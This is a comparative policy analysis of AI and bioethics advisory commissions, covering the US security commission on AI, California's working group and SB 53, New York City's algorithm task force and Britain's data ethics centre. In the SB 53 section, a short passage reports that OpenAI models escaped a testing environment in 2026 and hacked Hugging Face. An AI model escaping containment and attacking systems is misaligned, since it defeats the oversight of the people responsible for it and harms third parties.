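The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence drafted legal text itself, whereas the European Union's expert group, working in the same years, wrote principles and left officials to turn them into law. Congress mainly wanted the commission's advice on keeping the United States ahead in military technology, so it was not an ethics commission, but it shows what a well-connected panel on AI can achieve. In 2024 California's governor set up a smaller group to consider a more contested question, how far the state should control the companies that develop frontier AI.

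### The security commission and the defence bill

Congress created the security commission in its 2018 defence act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018) describes a broad mandate that included the risks of military AI, its implications for international law, and the ethics of future uses in defence.

The commission had fifteen members. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one each, the defence secretary chose two, and the commerce secretary chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Other members held senior posts at Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Two of the six committees were the armed services committees, which write the annual defence bill, so some of the legislators who would receive the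 commission's advice had chosen some of its members.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and legislators add other measures to it because it is almost certain to become law. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed this way. Opponents of embryo research used a similar method with their budget rider in the 1990s.

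The commission planned its work around the defence bill. After an interim report in November 2019, it sent Congress and the president more recommendations during 2020, without waiting for its final report in March 2021. Where a proposal needed legislation, the staff drafted text that a committee could copy into its bill. The President's Commission had done the same for state legislators with its model law on the definition of death.

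Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch, in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, that legislators had put 19 of its recommendations into the 2021 defence act. Hers is the best available count of adopted recommendations. President Trump vetoed the act over other matters, and Congress overrode him. Rigler also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department. By comparison, RAND found no legislation based on the advice of President Clinton's bioethics commission.

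Rigler, who had worked for the commission, gives the number of recommendations adopted, 19, but not the number made. One batch in July 2020 contained 35, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The commission made other recommendations that year, so the adoption rate must have been below 19/35, or 54 per cent. Her count came too early to include anything Congress did with the final report.

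The commission's influence is harder to estimate. Congress already wanted to spend more on military AI, and would probably have passed some of the 19 measures without the commission. Few of the measures had organised opponents. The 19 included testing recruits for computational thinking, paying for AI research outside the military, and training personnel departments to recruit AI specialists. They gave several agencies money or staff and did not require any company to stop doing anything.

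The commissioners also disagreed little. They approved the July batch unanimously, and Work said they were "all of the same mind" about what the government had to do, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. The final report took up one bitterly contested subject when it recommended developing fully autonomous weapons, for use only with commanders' authorisation and in line with international law. None of the members came from the campaign to ban such weapons, so their agreement is weak evidence that a more mixed panel would have made the same recommendation.

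Unlike most commissions, the NSCAI stayed open after its final report. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes a plan to spend six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, mainly to get specific proposals into the next defence bill. Funding a commission to lobby for six more months is an inexpensive way to address Capron's worry about what happens to a report after its commission closes.

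### Conflicts of interest and closed meetings

Critics objected that people with a financial interest in AI were telling the government to buy more of it. Schmidt had large technology investments and kept investing in AI companies while he was chair. His representatives replied that he had complied with the disclosure rules. The commission's defenders could also argue that Congress had wanted people who understood the technology, and in 2018 many such people worked for a handful of companies.

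That reply justifies having industry members, but not making one of them chair. The objection is also stronger here than it was for Germany's commission on automated driving, because the security commission was recommending public spending from which its members' companies could expect to profit. The industry members of the German commission were discussing limits on their own products.

Outsiders found it hard to judge how much this mattered because they could not watch the commission work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research organisation that sued for access in 2019, said the commission opened none of its full or working group meetings to the public in its first year. The case depended on the Freedom of Information Act, which makes agencies release past records on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which makes advisory bodies announce their meetings,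 open them to the public and publish their papers.

The government argued that the commission was exempt from the first law, but Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December 2019. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes him comparing the government, which had asked him not to read the law literally, to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The two sides then disputed whether a body that counts as an agency under one law can also be an advisory committee under the other. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), McFadden held that it can. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reports that he ruled this way because the members were not federal employees.

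The commission approved the batch of 35 recommendations at its first public plenary on 20 July 2020. EPIC settled the case a year later (EPIC, 2021). The ruling came too late to open the early meetings, where the members had set their priorities. But there is no sign that openness reduced the commission's influence, since Congress passed the act containing the 19 recommendations about five months after the first public meeting. The open-meetings law also lets a body close a session to discuss classified material, so national security could not justify closing every meeting.

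### From a veto to a working group

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a frontier AI bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangers, pay for annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

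Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of how people used the models. The same day he announced an expert group to help the state develop "workable guardrails". The group could not make rules, and Newsom did not have to respond to it.

Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models:

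- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley

Their co-authors came from the same three institutions and Harvard. The authors included no company employees, trade unionists or members of the general public, which made them a much narrower group than the Warnock Committee. Newsom had asked for a scientific analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks, which partly explains this choice of authors.

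### The draft and the final report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma: a state that regulates before it understands the risks may write useless rules, but one that waits for proof may act too late. The working group proposed beginning with laws that produce evidence. Because developers know most about their own models, the group wanted the state to use their expertise but make sure that outsiders can check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

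They supported the second half with historical examples. Tobacco and oil companies knew their products caused harm but withheld research from the public or misrepresented it. Seat belts showed that a safety rule need not make a product less useful.

On 18 March 2025, the working group published a draft that two dozen outside experts had reviewed, and invited comments. More than 60 people and organisations replied. Universities, companies and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the replies. Some commenters thought the tobacco comparison unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and work with outside testers. Others asked for an exact definition of "incident" or doubted that California had enough skilled officials to regulate AI.

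The critics disagreed most clearly about training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Some considered it a necessary test of which models to regulate, while others wanted the group to reject it more firmly. The authors summarised the criticisms without naming the critics and said they still disagreed with many of the criticisms.

The final report, published on 17 June, argued more strongly than the draft against using compute as the only test. It also discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, and emphasised that the state should define reportable incidents narrowly at first so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. It kept the tobacco case but said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

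The report's biggest addition to the draft was new evidence of danger. In the three months since the draft, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. The report still took no position on any bill.

### What SB 53 kept

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre called CalCompute. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, attributes these additions to the working group's recommendations.

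Two months of bargaining followed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill by September to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill. Several business associations still opposed it, or opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

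Not every change helped the companies. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final bill lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The comparison below uses the law's text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

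| Subject | Report, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices, security and testing | Developers should disclose all three | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Adopted |
| Training data and how people use models | More disclosure of both | No requirement, though a separate 2024 law covers training data | Dropped |
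| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The public may also report | Adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report risks in good faith, even if nobody has broken a law, and consider covering contractors | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on such risks | Weakened |
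| Third-party evaluation | Independent checks on developers' claims | Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators | Weakened |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Recommended | None | Dropped |
| Which developers to cover | Do not rely on compute alone, and make the test easy to update | Compute alone for the basic duties, compute and revenue for the rest. Only the legislature can change the figures | Weakened |

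The law is weakest on verification, the second half of "trust but verify". The working group named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information in its sixth principle as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into the opening of SB 53 almost word for word, but left out third-party evaluations. The law requires developers to disclose publicly what role outside evaluators played, but apparently doesn't require them to use any.

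SB 53's whistleblower rules depart less from the working group's report than they seem to. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection, and legislators did remove contractors. But the working group had only raised the question of whether to cover contractors, and it noted the drawbacks of doing so. Employees who don't qualify under SB 53 can still report violations of it under California's general whistleblower law.

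The law's way of selecting developers is odder, because it relies on the kinds of measures that Newsom and his own experts had criticized. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by size and cost, and his experts had then warned against using compute as the only test and against using ordinary measures of company size.

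### Whether the report broke the deadlock

On one account, the working group did change policy. Wiener and Newsom had reached a stalemate in 2024, the group proposed a middle course, and within a year Wiener had written a law that Newsom signed. The participants, who all had reason to be pleased with the report's influence, give this account. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for convening the group, and its three leaders say the law moves California towards their principles.

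The sequence of drafts gives this account some support. SB 53 had no transparency or incident-reporting duties before the report and gained both just after it. But Wiener did not need the working group to think of them, because SB 1047 had already contained safety protocols, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, with a 72-hour deadline according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York and Illinois were also considering similar bills, as the report mentions. Most of SB 53 came from SB 1047, minus the parts its opponents disliked most.

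On the other account, the veto and the companies had determined the outcome before the experts wrote their report. After Newsom's veto in September 2024, it was clear that he would refuse a bill with compulsory shutdown powers, whatever the experts wrote. The main developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them to do so changed little for them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker final version to lobbying by the technology industry.

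The audits are the best evidence for this second account, because the working group and the industry disagreed about them. The group had called third-party assessment essential, but legislators still dropped the audits. The recommendations that became law were the ones companies would accept.

The working group probably had more influence on whether California got a law in 2025 than on what the law contained. Newsom probably would not have signed more than a transparency bill that year, but he could have vetoed that too. The group's report made a second veto awkward, because he would have been rejecting advice he had asked for. It also let him approve duties resembling some of those in SB 1047 without admitting that his veto of that bill had been a mistake, much as Germany's energy commission had helped Christian Democrats reverse their vote on nuclear power.

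### SB 53 in late 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was still in force in November. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, must publish annual summaries starting in January 2027.

In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener considers the narrowing a mistake. This could happen because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm generally has to come from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model counts only if it materially raises such a risk.

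During the bargaining of 2025, legislators had limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. The working group bears a little of the responsibility, because it had advised starting with a narrow definition. But it had also advised frequent reviews to catch risks that the definition missed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

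California has since returned to much of what it dropped. Moses lists two further laws, one creating a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other requiring AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent checks, wider incident reporting and "kill switches". A kill switch was a central requirement of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

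Some of the original authors have also returned to the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others, 2026) argues that California needs more capable evaluators and fuller incident reports, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates.

The greatest threat to SB 53 is federal preemption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a new attempt, a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and SB 53 is such a law.

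A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would replace them with stronger federal rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. California cannot stop a release under SB 53, so people who want stricter control of frontier AI could reasonably accept that trade. The House draft would be a worse trade for them, and one safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

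Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said Congress was unlikely to act on the main dangers of AI before the November elections. The Justice Department has a separate task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that the state has accepted as equally strict.

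## New York City's algorithm task force and Britain's data ethics centre

When New York City's task force on automated decisions reported in 2019, there was no pending bill for its advice to inform, as there was for California's working group six years later. The task force also never received a full list of the systems it was supposed to study. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which started work at about the same time, had its own staff and budget, but ministers never gave it the legal independence they had promised. The governments adopted some of each body's recommendations, but neither body changed policy much.

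### A task force in place of a list

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of software they used for policing, imposing penalties or targeting services. City officials replied that this would create security risks and let people game the systems. A later draft would have required only a public list of the systems and their purposes. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history compiled by critics of the process, reports that the council removed that requirement too in December. The mayor's office had rejected compulsory reporting because it would reveal proprietary information, according to InfoQ (2018).

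What was left was a task force, which the council approved by 47 votes to 0. Under New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), the mayor appointed the members and the chair, and they had 18 months to report. They had to recommend, among other things:

- which systems needed oversight
- how someone affected by an automated decision could get an explanation
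- how the city could find out whether a system disadvantaged people because of race, age, disability or similar characteristics
- what the city should publish about each system

The law gave the task force no right to demand information from agencies. It also stated that nobody had to follow the recommendations, or to disclose anything that was proprietary or might interfere with police work. The council had earlier failed to get a list from the mayor. It then asked the task force, which the mayor appointed, to do work that required one.

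Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. It had twenty members. Eleven came from outside the city government, among them computer scientists, civil rights lawyers and the head of a technology trade association. The other nine, including all three chairs, were city officials. The outsiders' majority gave them little power because the task force wrote its recommendations by consensus.

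### The members' public objections

The task force's members spent months debating what counts as an automated decision system. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that helps to make decisions. That could include a spreadsheet, and officials feared rules that would apply to every one in the city. Several outside members wanted to keep the definition broad, because even a simple formula can decide whether somebody gets benefits.

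Real examples might have helped settle this, but the task force's members had none. On 4 April 2019, two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the Microsoft researcher Solon Barocas, told the council in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) that the city had not identified "even a single system" despite many requests. The day before the hearing, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples at some point. It cited privacy and security concerns, which Stoyanovich and Barocas thought nobody could weigh without basic details of the systems.

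The members had also designed a standard form for describing a system, called an "ADS Card". Stoyanovich and Barocas said the city had made them abandon it without a clear explanation. They asked the council to give the task force a legal right to request information, and more time if it needed it, but the council did neither. At the same hearing, the chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, revealed that the city did not plan to produce a list.

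The city eventually showed the members four systems, from its transport, police, education and fire departments. It had others, including a child welfare tool first used in May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the task force. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the tool ranks open investigations by how likely a child is to suffer severe harm, and reviewers use the ranking to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 cases a year for an extra check. If the task force had examined this tool, it could have asked whether the agency's past records were a fair basis for prediction, or whether parents should be told about the ranking.

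### What the 2019 report said

The report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gave advice general enough to suit almost any system. Its main proposal was a central "Organizational Structure" to write guidelines, help agencies and answer the public's questions. Agencies would identify their most important systems, report on them to this body, check them for unequal effects and publish information about them where the law allowed.

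The task force's members collected more than 400 recommendations, and according to their report, reaching consensus sometimes "meant adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Members disagreed about whether the central body should have enforcement powers, so the report left those powers out. They also never agreed on a definition of an automated decision system.

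De Blasio published the report on 19 November 2019 and signed an order the same day creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. The officer would report to Thamkittikasem, the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations. Stoyanovich, who had complained to the council seven months earlier, called the order "a necessary step" towards making the recommendations concrete (New York City Office of the Mayor, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order to Establish Algorithms Management and Policy*, 2019).

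Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who had attended early meetings in place of an appointed member, was harsher in *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, written for Fast Company. He complained that only eight of the report's 36 pages contained recommendations, and said the city had withheld performance data and other details on dozens of systems. His remark that the members "never got the data" is a little too strong, because they saw the four examples after he left in January 2019. The city's spokeswoman told MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, that the report showed "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations" (MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*).

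Richardson's history came out two weeks after the official report, but its contributors had written it before the report's release and did not review the report's contents. They wanted any future task force to have the power to obtain information and the money to hire its own experts. They also called for a permanent, independent body that could enforce rules against agencies. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which Cahn had founded, pointed out in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the new officer had no budget yet and no guarantee of getting a full list of systems.

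### What the city did afterwards

The officer's post lasted about two years. De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, abolished it in 2022 and gave its duties to a new technology office, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). De Blasio had created the post by executive order, so Adams could abolish it without the council's approval.

The list fared better. A week after the task force reported, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their systems every year, which the council later passed. The Office of Technology & Innovation counted 31 tools in its first annual report, for 2022, and 86 for 2025. The office also found a workable definition, under which a tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects people's rights, benefits, safety or access to services.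 The lists may still be incomplete, since 39 of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025 reported no tools, and the council has complained, according to Government Technology, that compliance has been inconsistent.

The task force deserves some credit for this law because it had recommended reporting and publication, but Vacca's draft had contained a public list before the task force existed. The refusal to give task force members a list may have helped Koo's bill more than anything in their report, because it showed the council that agencies would not volunteer the information.

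Adams published an AI plan with 37 goals in 2023. Commenting on it in NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*, Stoyanovich said it pained her that the city was "not very far along" after starting first. In November 2025 the council unanimously passed three bills known as the GUARD Act. They create an office to assess agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, and require citywide standards for fairness, privacy and independent evaluation, which is close to what the critics had asked for in 2019. City & State (2026) reported in July that the city was late in setting up the office. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that a state audit a month later found the city had only partly carried out AI recommendations from 2023.

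### Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a standing commission on artificial intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would advise the government on principles and any regulation that AI required. The Conservative manifesto of 2017 promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission. That November's budget announced the body as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would cover more than AI and would also encourage innovation.

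Ministers placed the centre inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In 2018 they said they intended to establish it and define its role through an Act of Parliament. They also promised to respond publicly to its recommendations. Parliament passed no such Act, so the centre had no legal powers and nothing obliged ministers to keep it open. Its staff were civil servants. Its board, announced in November 2018, came from outside government and included the Bishop of Oxford and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also on the EU's expert group.

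The centre's chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual, England's exam regulator. In the summer of 2020, with exams cancelled because of Covid, Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and the government abandoned the results after protests. The centre was studying bias in algorithms at the time. It had not designed Ofqual's system, but sharing a chair with Ofqual made it look less independent.

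The centre's first major review, published in February 2020, dealt with online targeting, the use of personal data to decide what people see on the internet. It recommended that a regulator oversee platforms' recommendation systems, with powers to demand information and to give independent researchers access to platforms' data. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to consider how their algorithms expose people to illegal content and children to harmful content, and gives the regulator, Ofcom, strong powers to obtain information. The Act required Ofcom only to study researchers' access, but a 2025 law let ministers make rules about it.

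The review on bias followed in November 2020. Its clearest proposal was to require public bodies to publish information about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals. A year later the government issued a standard form for doing so, which the centre had helped develop. Using the form was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that central departments would have to use it. The requirement was set by policy rather than law, and in 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was still complaining about slow progress.

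From 2021 the centre did less of this kind of advising and more practical work with public bodies and companies. It published a plan for an AI assurance industry, in which outside firms would test and certify AI systems, and it surveyed public attitudes to data and AI. In September 2023 the government disbanded its advisory board without a public announcement. In February 2024 the centre, already a weaker version of the standing commission that MPs had wanted in 2016, became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

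### Access, independence and timing

Lack of information best explains why New York's report was vague. Stoyanovich and Barocas predicted in April 2019 that a report based on hypothetical examples would be "abstract and inapplicable in practice", and the report was much as they had feared. The later annual lists show that the city could have compiled at least a partial list at the time. Still, better information would not have settled every dispute. Members who opposed enforcement powers would probably have opposed them even after seeing fifty systems, and the need for consensus would still have given them a veto.

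The British centre also had no power to demand information, yet its proposal on public-sector algorithms was far more specific than anything in the New York report. A body can recommend that agencies disclose their systems without knowing every system they use. But it needs details about those systems to say which are unfair or how to fix them, as the New York law called for.

In New York, the lack of information is hard to separate from the lack of independence, because the officials who chaired the task force also decided what its members could see. The National Commission started in a similar position, but its members chose their own chair and got rid of the director they had been given, while New York's members could only complain. An independent chair might have pressed the agencies harder, but the agencies could still have refused because the task force had no legal right to information.

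The British case shows the risk of dependence more clearly. Because the centre had no statutory basis, ministers could end its board and rename it without asking Parliament, and they did. The lack of a statute is a weaker explanation for why the centre's advice had little effect. Independence might not have led the government to adopt more of the recommendations, and being inside government probably helped with the transparency standard, since the centre's staff could develop it with the officials who would issue it.

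The British record fits the timing explanation fairly well. When the centre reported on online targeting, the government had already proposed an online safety regulator and was working out its powers, so the recommendations could be included in the planned law. No similar law was planned when the centre reported on bias, and that report's main proposal took more than three years to become a requirement even within government. But the targeting report may not have had more influence, despite its better timing. Ministers had planned to give the regulator powers to obtain information before the centre recommended them, while the transparency standard that followed the bias report might not have existed without the centre.

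By 2023 the British government had urgent decisions to make about frontier AI, and it turned to a new task force that could recruit specialists and negotiate access to companies' models. The centre's board closed less than two months before ministers hosted an international summit on AI safety. A standing body is supposed to be ready when urgent decisions arise, but that helps only if ministers consult it.

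The council removed the disclosure rules from Vacca's bill before New York's task force met, so the task force had no pending decision to inform. The mayor could then satisfy its main recommendation by appointing one official. The timing does not explain why the report was vague, though, because even a council ready to legislate would have received eight pages that named no system and proposed no enforcement powers.

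## Which features separate the influential commissions from the ignored ones

New York's task force and Britain's data ethics centre both lacked independence, but so did the American National Commission at first, and it still changed federal rules. The table below compares fourteen commissions and similar bodies to help identify which features are associated with influence.

| Case | Appointed by | Members | Mandate | Time allowed or taken | Decision pending? | Duty to respond? | From report to law | Outcome |
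|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Commission, 1974–78 | Health secretary | 11 | One main subject plus extras | 4 months for fetal research, 3 years for the rest | Yes, on fetal research | Yes | 3 months for fetal research rules | About half of ten reports had a large effect |
| US Ethics Advisory Board, 1977–80 | Health department | 13 | Narrow on IVF | About a year on IVF | Yes, a grant application | No | No law | No action |
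| US President's Commission, 1980–83 | President | 11 | Broad | About 3 years | Rarely | Yes | 10 years for common research rules | Three or four of ten reports had a large effect |
| UK Warnock Committee, 1982–84 | Ministers | 16 | Broad within one field | 2 years | No | No | 6 years | Main proposals on embryo research enacted |
| Canadian Royal Commission, 1989–93 | Federal government | 7, then 9, then 5 | Very broad | 4 years | No | No | 10 years | Mostly enacted, but court struck down most licensing |
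| US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1996–2001 | President | 17 | Broad, but narrow on cloning | 90 days for cloning | Yes, on cloning and stem cells | Not by statute | No law | Some agency guidelines |
| US President's Council on Bioethics, 2002–09 | President | 18 | Broad | About 7 years | Yes, on cloning | Not by statute | No law on cloning | Little adopted |
| German energy commission, 2011 | Chancellor | 17 | Narrow | 8 weeks | Yes | No | 1 month | Nuclear exit enacted |
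| German driving commission, 2016–17 | Transport minister | 14 | Narrow | 9 months | No | No | 4 years | Some crash rules enacted |
| EU expert group on AI, 2018–20 | European Commission | 52 | Broad | 10 months for guidelines | No | No | 5 years | Guidelines shaped duties for high-risk AI |
| US security commission on AI, 2018–21 | Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries | 15 | Broad | About 3 years | Yes, the yearly defence bill | No | 5 months for a 2020 batch | 19 recommendations enacted |
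| New York City task force, 2018–19 | Mayor | 20 | Broad | 18 months | No | No | Reporting law by 2022 | Little adopted |
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018–24 | Ministers | Outside board, civil service staff | Broad | No deadline | Only on online safety | Promised, not in law | 3 years for online safety | Partly adopted |
| California working group, 2024–25 | Governor | 3 leaders plus academic co-authors | Narrow | 9 months | Yes | No | 3 months | Disclosure enacted, outside checks mostly dropped |

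The last column mostly records adoption, not influence. The case for influence is strongest for the National Commission, the Warnock Committee and Germany's driving commission. It is among the weakest for the German energy commission, because the chancellor had changed course before the commission met, even though the fastest law followed its report.

### Membership

The number of members explains very little about which commissions were influential. Most had between 11 and 20, including both the Warnock Committee and New York's task force.

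Keeping people with a stake in the technology in a minority does not seem to reliably separate influential commissions from ignored ones. Researchers were a minority on the influential National Commission, as were doctors and scientists on the Warnock Committee. But legislators also used the work of the EU's expert group, where industry held half the seats, and of the American security commission, which a technology investor chaired. New York's task force had a majority of outsiders and achieved little. Internal conflict did not prevent influence in Canada, where the commission lost four of its original members in a public quarrel but most of its main proposals became law.

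Membership seems to have had more effect on what the commissions recommended than on whether governments followed the advice. Industry members of the EU's expert group on AI reportedly pushed to remove its "red lines", the uses of AI that should never be allowed. Nobody on the US National Security Commission on AI came from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

### Breadth of mandate

Having a narrow question did not consistently separate the influential commissions from the ignored ones. Both German commissions and the California group had narrow questions, and laws followed all three reports. Gray found that the National Commission did worst on the extra topics Congress had added to its main subject. But the Ethics Advisory Board also had a narrow question, about IVF, and the health department did nothing with the answer. President Clinton's commission had an even narrower question,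 about cloning, and Congress passed no law. The EU group, the security commission and Canada's commission all had broad mandates, and much of their advice became law.

In *Public Inquiries' Terms of Reference*, Kennedy compares the mandates of three Canadian inquiries with a good reputation and three with a bad one. He concludes that a government should define precisely what an inquiry must investigate but leave it largely free to recommend the policies it chooses. These inquiries mostly examined past failures, such as contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario. His advice applies less directly to a commission on a new technology, which has no single event to investigate.

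### Timing

A decision was already pending in all four of the fastest results in the table: the American rules on fetal research, Germany's nuclear exit, the 2021 defence act and California's disclosure law. Where no decision was pending, a law usually took four to ten years.

However, the Ethics Advisory Board, Clinton's commission and President Bush's council also reported while decisions were pending, and none of their reports led to a law. The outcome if nobody acts seems to matter more than timing. Opponents of research benefited from inaction in 1979 but not in 1975.

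Timing explains how quickly a commission influences law better than it explains whether the commission has any influence. Warnock, the EU group and the German driving commission all shaped laws, even though nobody was about to pass those laws when the commissions reported.

### Somebody ready to act

This explanation fits the table best. Chancellor Merkel wanted a way out of nuclear power, and the congressional committees that wrote the defence bill had helped choose the security commission's members. But New York's mayor had already refused to publish the list that the task force needed.

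But the official or legislature that is ready to follow a commission's advice must also have the power to enact it. Clinton wanted a ban on cloning children and sent Congress a bill, but he could not pass it himself. The Warnock Committee is harder to fit to this pattern, because Parliament was not ready to follow its advice on embryo research in 1985 and only became ready later.

Explaining a commission's influence by the government's readiness to act is also circular if the only evidence of readiness is that the government acted. The evidence has to predate the report. In California it does, since Senator Wiener introduced his bill five months before the working group's final report. It does in Germany too, but there the evidence of readiness is also evidence against the commission's influence.

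One American commission on public finance had both good timing and willing leaders. Brookings' *When and why does Congress create fiscal commissions?* describes how President Reagan appointed it, under the economist Alan Greenspan, when the Social Security pension fund was months from insolvency. The members failed to agree at first, but a smaller group then worked out a compromise in private meetings, often with White House officials present. Reagan and the Democratic speaker of the House supported the compromise, which became the basis of the 1983 reforms.

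President Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt faced no such deadline. It needed 14 of its 18 members to approve a plan and got 11, and it received little support from the White House or congressional leaders. The two cases suggest that urgency and leadership matter, but we can't tell from them how much each matters, because Greenspan's commission had both.

The table provides little evidence on whether a duty to respond makes a commission more influential. Statutes imposed this duty for only the first two national bioethics commissions, and each had successes and failures.

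### Tama's study of security commissions

Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* compares all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama counted a body as a commission if it was temporary and purely advisory, included at least one private citizen, and had to report within four years. He left out the commissions on closing military bases because the president and Congress had to accept or reject those commissions' lists as a whole.

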